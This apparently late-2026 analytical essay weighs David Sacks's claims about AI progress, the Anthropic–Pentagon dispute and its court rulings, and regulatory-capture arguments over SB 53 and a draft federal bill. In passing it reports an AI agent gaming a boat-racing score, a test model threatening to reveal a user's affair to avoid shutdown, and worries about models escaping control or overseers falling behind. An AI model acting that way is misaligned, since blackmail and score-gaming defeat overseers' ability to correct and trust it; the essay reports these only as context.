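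### Do the leading models still cluster?

On many tests, leading AI models do leapfrog one another, as Sacks described. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it published a table of 19 results against three rival models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run site, counted 13 results in which Argon led, one tie and five in which it trailed. On the one headline claim that an outside body had checked, Argon led by a small margin of 1.9 points.

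Models that are nearly level on ordinary benchmarks can be far apart on longer and less predictable work, such as the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In this test, AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the percentage of projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI has since released a newer model, so the gap may not last.

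Published scores also omit the models that companies don't release. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when its internal ones are included. This weakens Sacks's test, because a company pulling ahead through self-improvement might use its best model for research and sell a weaker one, and the public rankings would then stay close for some time.

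A simpler problem with using clustering as evidence is that it shows only that no company has a large lead. It doesn't show that progress is slow, because several companies could speed up together and their scores would remain close while the models became much more powerful.

Sacks's point about specialization has some support in Argon's table, where Google's model led in most rows and trailed in others. But Claude Fable 5.2 is a general model, and it did best on an index of varied commercial projects. A model also doesn't have to be all-knowing to be dangerous, and one that was excellent at breaking into computers would be a serious problem even if it was mediocre at poetry.

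### How good are the cheap open models?

Sacks's figures for open models have held up well. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can run by downloading its weights, the numbers it learned in training. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo's score was 76% of Claude's, a little below the range Sacks gave for capability, and it cost 10% as much to run, which is at the low end of his range for cost.

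Sacks had also hoped that more American companies would release open models, because China had "gone all-in" on them. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models, though China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

However, a ratio of test scores is a crude measure of capability. The tasks that a cheaper model fails are usually the hardest ones, and those may be the most valuable to a customer or let a criminal do the most damage. Opus 5.5 was also no longer Anthropic's strongest public model when Ergo came out. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

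### Do people still have to prompt and check?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and usually does better on shorter ones.

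The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of improvement is therefore much better established than the figure of 27 hours.

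Sacks wrote that models "must be heavily prompted". A model that can complete a task that would take a person several days needs far less prompting than the ones he was describing. It still needs someone to choose the task, and the evidence on how well models choose and judge supports him. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training one to pick a promising line of research is much harder because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

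OpenAI's experience is similar. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported in September that the company's agents were doing three days of work for every day of work its human researchers did. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. By November the agents were finishing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model). OpenAI described humans as "still central".

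The output still needs checking, as Sacks said, but a program can now often check code and mathematics in place of a person. A success rate of 46% also looks different to an employer than to a safety researcher, because the employer can throw away the failures and keep the rest, provided that someone or something can tell them apart.

Sacks's argument about jobs rested on this need for people, and it was the weakest inference in the post. He quoted the saying that people will lose their jobs not to AI but "to someone who uses AI better than you". Even if that is true, those people still lose their jobs. If one designer with AI can do the work of three, and customers want no more design than before, two designers are out of work even though a human wrote every prompt. Whether that happens depends on demand, prices and how quickly people can move to other work, and Sacks discussed none of these.

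The early figures did not settle the matter. Lichtenberg cited a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which layoffs rose 140% in July 2025, with nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". The second category is broad, and companies may prefer to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% is better evidence of what AI can do. The index doesn't measure unemployment, because a freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want. In August 2025 Sacks could say that AI was nowhere near doing a professional's work from start to finish, but by late 2026 it was doing so on about two freelance projects in five.

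### Catastrophe without a rapid take-off

If Sacks is right about everything so far, and no AI ever gets far ahead of its rivals, that would remove one argument for expecting catastrophe. Some other arguments would become less urgent, since slower progress gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

The absence of a take-off would not remove the danger of misuse. In the same report in which Google found no significant acceleration of AI research, it also assessed at length whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or manipulate people. Google could think these risks worth testing without believing in a take-off. An AI that helps a terrorist make a virus is dangerous even if four other companies sell equally good ones.

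People could also lose control gradually, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Companies give AI agents more work each year because the agents are cheap and usually right, and the staff who are meant to check them fall behind. If people must verify the output, as Sacks himself says, this is a reason for concern, because OpenAI's agents already do more work than its researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was worried in September 2026 even though no take-off had been completed. Kahn reported that he described AI as an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown. Stuart Russell's argument for preparing now also never depended on AGI being close.

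Sacks answered the fear of a single AI taking over by quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI, with none strong enough to dominate. Rivals can restrain each other in this way, which is an advantage over a world with one all-powerful system. The balance works less well if the systems share a flaw, which is possible when companies train them by similar methods. Competition also gives each company a reason to spend less time on testing, as Kokotajlo had warned.

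The balance may not help at all against misuse. Defenders can use good AI too, but an attacker needs only one capable model without effective safeguards, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The cheap, capable and widely available models that Sacks counted as good news make a monopoly less likely but increase the danger of misuse.

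## Why did the White House attack Anthropic?

Sacks had attacked a set of predictions in August 2025, and in October he attacked Anthropic. An essay by one of the company's founders prompted the October attack, but the administration and Anthropic had already disagreed for months about state AI laws, chip sales to China and what the government could do with Claude. In February 2026, the disagreement about government use led Trump to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

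### Clark's essay

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and ran its policy work. He gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on October 13, 2025, as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*.

He starts by recalling that as a child he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, but when he switched on the light, they turned out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have switched on the light and found real creatures. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also complains that some unnamed people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

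Clark's argument is more ordinary than his imagery. For a decade, he had watched AI systems become more capable as developers gave them more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle to further progress. He thinks developers grow these systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands the result. He also thinks the systems sometimes pursue goals their makers didn't intend. His example comes from a boat-racing video game that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI to get a high score in the game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove the boat in circles, hit walls and set the boat on fire so that it could keep running over the same high-scoring barrel.

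Clark says there is no difference between that boat and a language model trained to be helpful. This exaggerates the similarity, because a language model has learned what people usually mean from a huge amount of human writing, while the boat learned only from a score. But both can satisfy the measure their trainers chose without doing what the trainers wanted.

His other reason for fear was that AI had begun to help build its successors, though he said this was not yet "self-improving AI". He was less careful about consciousness. He said in a preamble that it made no difference to his argument whether AI was really self-aware or only acted that way, but he later wrote that the systems were "increasingly self-aware" and would therefore "surely" come to think about how they wanted to be designed.

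Clark describes himself as an optimist about both the pace of progress and the chance of making AI safe, but also as "deeply afraid". His proposals are mild: he wants the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and AI systems that misbehave, and he doesn't mention licenses, bans or state laws. But he also predicts that there "will surely be some crisis", and says a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". His stated purpose was to have transparency rules in place before a crisis, but a reader who already distrusted Anthropic could take the passage as a plan to use fear to win regulation.

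### The October exchange

On October 14, Sacks replied to Clark on X, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg).

In his reply, Sacks discussed Anthropic's motives and the effects of its lobbying. He didn't address whether Clark was right that developers do not understand their systems, or that AI was starting to help build its successors.

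Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But Sacks had intensified a frustration that had been building for months, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). In September, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) had reported that Anthropic stood out among AI companies for publicly distancing itself from Trump, even while it worked with the National Security Agency and the Pentagon.

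In later posts, Sacks said that Anthropic had set itself against the administration. He also accused it of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This charge needs separate evidence from the charge of regulatory capture, because a company would slant its model to the left to gain political influence but seek rules that burden its rivals to make money.

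Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and prominent Democratic donor, then defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support probably did little to help the company with Sacks, who already saw it as a political opponent.

Amodei tried to move the argument back to policy. On October 21 he published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which never named Sacks. It quoted Vance, who had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the government should "maximize as much of the good and minimize as much of the bad". Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Almost anyone could agree with Vance's sentence, including Sacks, because it doesn't specify which harms matter or who should prevent them. But quoting it let Amodei disagree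 with Sacks while siding with Vance, a more senior official.

Amodei also listed Anthropic's work with the government. In July the Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, and Claude was running on classified networks. The company had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with the president. These facts are good evidence that Anthropic did not refuse to work with the administration. They are weak evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can sell to the government and also lobby it for favorable rules.

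Amodei defended Anthropic's loyalty, its treatment of start-ups and the neutrality of its models. He didn't mention Clark's essay or defend its claim that AI is frightening.

### The disagreements behind it

Sacks's complaint about a "state regulatory frenzy" had some basis, because Anthropic had worked for state regulation. In the summer of 2025 it opposed the moratorium, a proposed ten-year federal bar on enforcing state AI laws. It then supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei answered that the moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and that many other organizations had opposed it too. The Senate had rejected it 99 to 1. Amodei said he would prefer a single national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. His account doesn't show that Anthropic was "principally responsible"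 for state regulation, and Sacks gave no evidence in his post that it was.

The administration's allies also objected that Anthropic had hired officials from the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra, for example, had coordinated technology and national security policy for Biden's National Security Council before he became Anthropic's head of national security. Amodei replied that every major AI company hires from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials. The hiring is weak evidence of hostility to the administration, because companies routinely hire people who know how government works, and in early 2025 the people who had just left government had worked for Biden. Still, officials who were dismantling Biden's AI policy had reason to notice that Anthropic had hired people who helped write it.

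Anthropic was more hawkish than the White House on chip exports. In the summer of 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for data centers and safety testing but called strict export controls one of the "crucial next steps". Amodei went further in October, writing that the real danger to the American lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", not a state law. He cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who agreed with him, and said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. Chhabra presented the argument about China to a Senate subcommittee that December in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

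Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them fits both the company's interests and its stated principles. But that support is hard to reconcile with the portrayal of Anthropic as a company that wants America to lose its nerve.

Amodei responded to the charge of "woke AI" by citing two studies. A January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other major companies' models. In a Stanford study, users rated many competing models as more biased than Anthropic's. The studies support his claim that Claude was not unusually biased, but they do not show that it was neutral. Amodei conceded that no model is fully balanced in every reply.

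The last grievance was about what the government could do with Claude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Government lawyers later cited this repeatedly in court. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

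National security agencies used a separate version with fewer limits. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without a human decision). Amodei barely mentioned such limits in his October statement, writing only that there were risks Anthropic would not take "even if they would make money". By then the Pentagon was about to ask Anthropic to drop the limits, or already had.

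### The Pentagon's demand

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began discussing with Anthropic how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued about these two with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months in emails that Judge Lin called consistently respectful.

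Amodei gave practical reasons for both limits. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". An agency can lawfully buy or collect scattered pieces of information about a person, and AI could assemble them for millions of people at once. Permission for "all lawful uses" would therefore cover more than Congress had in mind when it wrote the law.

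The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may conduct. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power". Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a software company to approve an exception. But the department did not have to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

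On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Congress had created the supply chain label in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. On February 26, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

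At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

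"Woke" is a poor description of the disagreement. Neither limit concerned race, gender or the political slant of Claude's answers, and many conservatives object to government surveillance of Americans. The libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union joined separate briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

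### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two different answers.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a top secret clearance and had recorded no concern about its supply chain until the dispute became public. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

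The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. This is possible in principle, since a developer shapes each new model and tests may miss hidden behavior. However, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

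On September 25, two of the three judges on a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation, which was made under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also gave weight to an Anthropic executive's earlier questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use.

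Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, since it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She also thought Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who openly enforces a contract's terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading lets the Pentagon drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The majority's reading also lets it punish that supplier, although the majority saw the exclusion as a "clean break" from a risky product. Thayer (2026) made the best case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that courts can review national security decisions and that companies may criticize the government, but he thought Judge Lin had given too little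 weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to end the contract, but a weaker one for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to give that order.

The two rulings leave Anthropic partly shut out of government work. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin's ruling stops the main civilian agencies that had cut ties from carrying out Trump's order, but it does not oblige anyone to buy Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the Pentagon case, arguing that the decision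 gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, noting that it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

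Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By September 2026 it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to finish within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government were friendlier. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on a new model. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

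### Did the doomer charge play a part?

Neither Trump nor Hegseth used the word "doomer" in the posts that announced the ban. Hegseth came closest when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Readers used to seeing effective altruists grouped with doomers would have recognized the insult. Hegseth had also issued an AI memo in January with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

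But Hegseth said Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations. He did not accuse it of exaggerating the danger of extinction. Michael reached a similar conclusion in his memo. He complained about Anthropic's terms of service, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its statements to the press and its questions about the operation abroad. He did not mention its warnings about catastrophe or its support for regulation.

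But Amodei told his staff, in a message that later leaked, that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. The appeals court in Washington rejected the explanation about regulation. It accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company over its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Judge Lin did find retaliation, but for Anthropic's public criticism of how the Pentagon wanted to use AI. So neither court found that the government had punished the company for being afraid of AI.

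The order of events also supports this. The Pentagon was negotiating to expand its use of Claude in the same season that Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he banned it. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would probably have kept its contract, regardless of what Clark wrote in his newsletter. The earlier quarrel may have made the punishment harsher, since officials who already regarded Anthropic as an ideological enemy had less reason to let it leave quietly. The court records can't show whether it did, because no other supplier is known to have refused the same terms.

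The Pentagon took up the argument about fear only after the ban. In September 2026, a top Pentagon official publicly rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI, days after it had spread widely online, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

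## Was Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would favor it, a charge separate from the Pentagon's complaint about contract terms. Part of his charge can be checked against the California law Anthropic endorsed in 2025 and the draft bill of its own that it showed Congress in 2026. The California law hardly affects start-ups, so it gives the charge little support. The draft bill gives it more, although many safety advocates disliked the bill for restraining Anthropic too little.

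### How a rule can help the companies it covers

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the state can do things that a company cannot do alone, such as pay it a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938. Such a rule may cost each passenger only a few dollars, which they barely notice, but it may earn a handful of airlines millions, which gives them a reason to hire lobbyists.

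Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that companies seeking such rules do better with respectable allies. The "Baptists and bootleggers" scheme in Andreessen's essay comes from Yandle's argument. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which sent customers to the bootleggers while the legal shops were closed. His account does not require anyone to lie, because the Baptists sincerely support the ban on moral grounds.

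*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $5 billion. The smaller company may have to raise its prices or close, and the larger one can pick up its customers.

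Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million, so the rule slightly favors the newcomer. If the newcomer grows past the threshold, it has to pay too, but by then the cost is about 1% of its revenue.

A revenue threshold exempts small companies, however large their models are. A compute threshold alone can cover a start-up that has no revenue but has raised enough money from investors to train a large model. If the compute threshold is fixed, it also covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

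Sacks's post claimed that Anthropic's fear was a tactic, that the rules Anthropic wanted would favor the company, and that it had caused the wave of state laws. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Is the fear sincere?

In 2016, Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat-racing AI that did not finish the race. That was about five years before they and their colleagues founded Anthropic, so it is unlikely that they invented their worry about AI to protect the business.

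In June 2025 Amodei published an essay in the *New York Times* asking Congress for transparency rules instead of the moratorium, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. He described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's affair unless the user dropped plans to shut it down. No law required Anthropic to disclose this, and the story may put off customers, though it can also be good publicity because a product that needs regulating sounds powerful.

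Anthropic's commercial interest is clearer in the dispute over open models. In July 2026 Sacks said on his podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The question was whether Chinese open models were tainted by theft if they were built by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Sacks said that treating them as tainted would hurt American companies such as Cursor and Thinking Machines, which had built on China's Kimi K2.5. He accepted that taking a company's model weights without permission would be theft, but he thought AI companies were inconsistent if they defended training on other people's published work and objected to others training on theirs.

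Sacks has a point about consistency, and cheap open models do threaten Anthropic's prices. This is decent evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests, but weak evidence that its fear is fake, since a company would probably object to rivals copying its product whether or not it worried about existential risk.

The charge of regulatory capture also depends less on sincerity than Sacks's word "fear-mongering" suggests. People who honestly fear a catastrophe can still write a rule that benefits their employer, and they may not notice that it does.

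### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It divides those developers by annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

| Duty for developers of models above 10^26 operations | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
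|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, reviewed yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |

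The basic facts include the model's release date, its languages, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A small company could write them up in an afternoon. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition does not cover offensive speech or political bias.

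The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill to spare start-ups, California Assembly analysts wrote in July 2025. By September, the threshold was $500 million.

The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that the thresholds at first covered only three models, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The law also started the planning process for a public computing cluster, which would mostly help people who cannot afford their own. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed the cluster among the law's benefits.

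SB 53 might cover a start-up that adapts someone else's very large open model, because the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. Even then, the start-up would have only the light duties until its revenue passed $500 million. There is therefore almost no support in SB 53 for Sacks's complaint about damage to the "startup ecosystem".

A better argument is that the law favors Anthropic over other large companies. Anthropic already published a safety framework and risk assessments, so the law added little to its costs. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers would face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and that the bill would create "a level playing field". Salop and Scheffman might have described this effect as raising the costs of rivals that disclose less.

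The advantage is probably small, because the legislators found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The companies it would hurt, such as Meta and xAI, are also far from being start-ups.

### Did Anthropic cause the state laws?

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53. Newsom had vetoed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators cited the experts' report in SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement may have helped the bill pass, but it came too late to be the reason Wiener wrote it.

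But Amodei was more involved in state policy than that endorsement suggests. On December 7, 2026, he described several years of personal work on AI rules, including a substitute for SB 1047, conversations with governors and support for tighter laws in several states, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Still, to show that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state laws, Sacks would need some reason to think they would have failed without the company.

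In November 2025, a leaked draft executive order repeated the accusation without naming a company. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported that the draft blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado. Colorado's 2024 law is an odd example because it is about discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, which has little to do with the catastrophes Anthropic warns about.

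### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had published in June.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

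The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

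Those numbers come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. The draft instead uses them to limit when the government may act.

#### Sacks's objection

Sacks replied the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced in part. He thought some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But he objected to the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's, and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

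A rough calculation supports him on compute. Suppose a start-up rents chips for $2 an hour, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much. On the same assumptions, reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million.

However, Anthropic's June proposals had a second test, which limited them to developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A start-up with a $14 million training run would fall far below both figures. Sacks's objection mostly fails if the October draft kept this test, but he was right if the draft dropped it. Anthropic described the draft as a version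 of the June proposals, which suggests that the test survived. Sacks's warning about "most of Silicon Valley" suggests that he thought it had not, or that he expected a great many companies to exceed its thresholds.

There is also a legitimate reason for a lower threshold. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Largely for this reason, Anthropic had called the threshold in SB 53 only "an acceptable starting point."

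#### The safety advocates' objection

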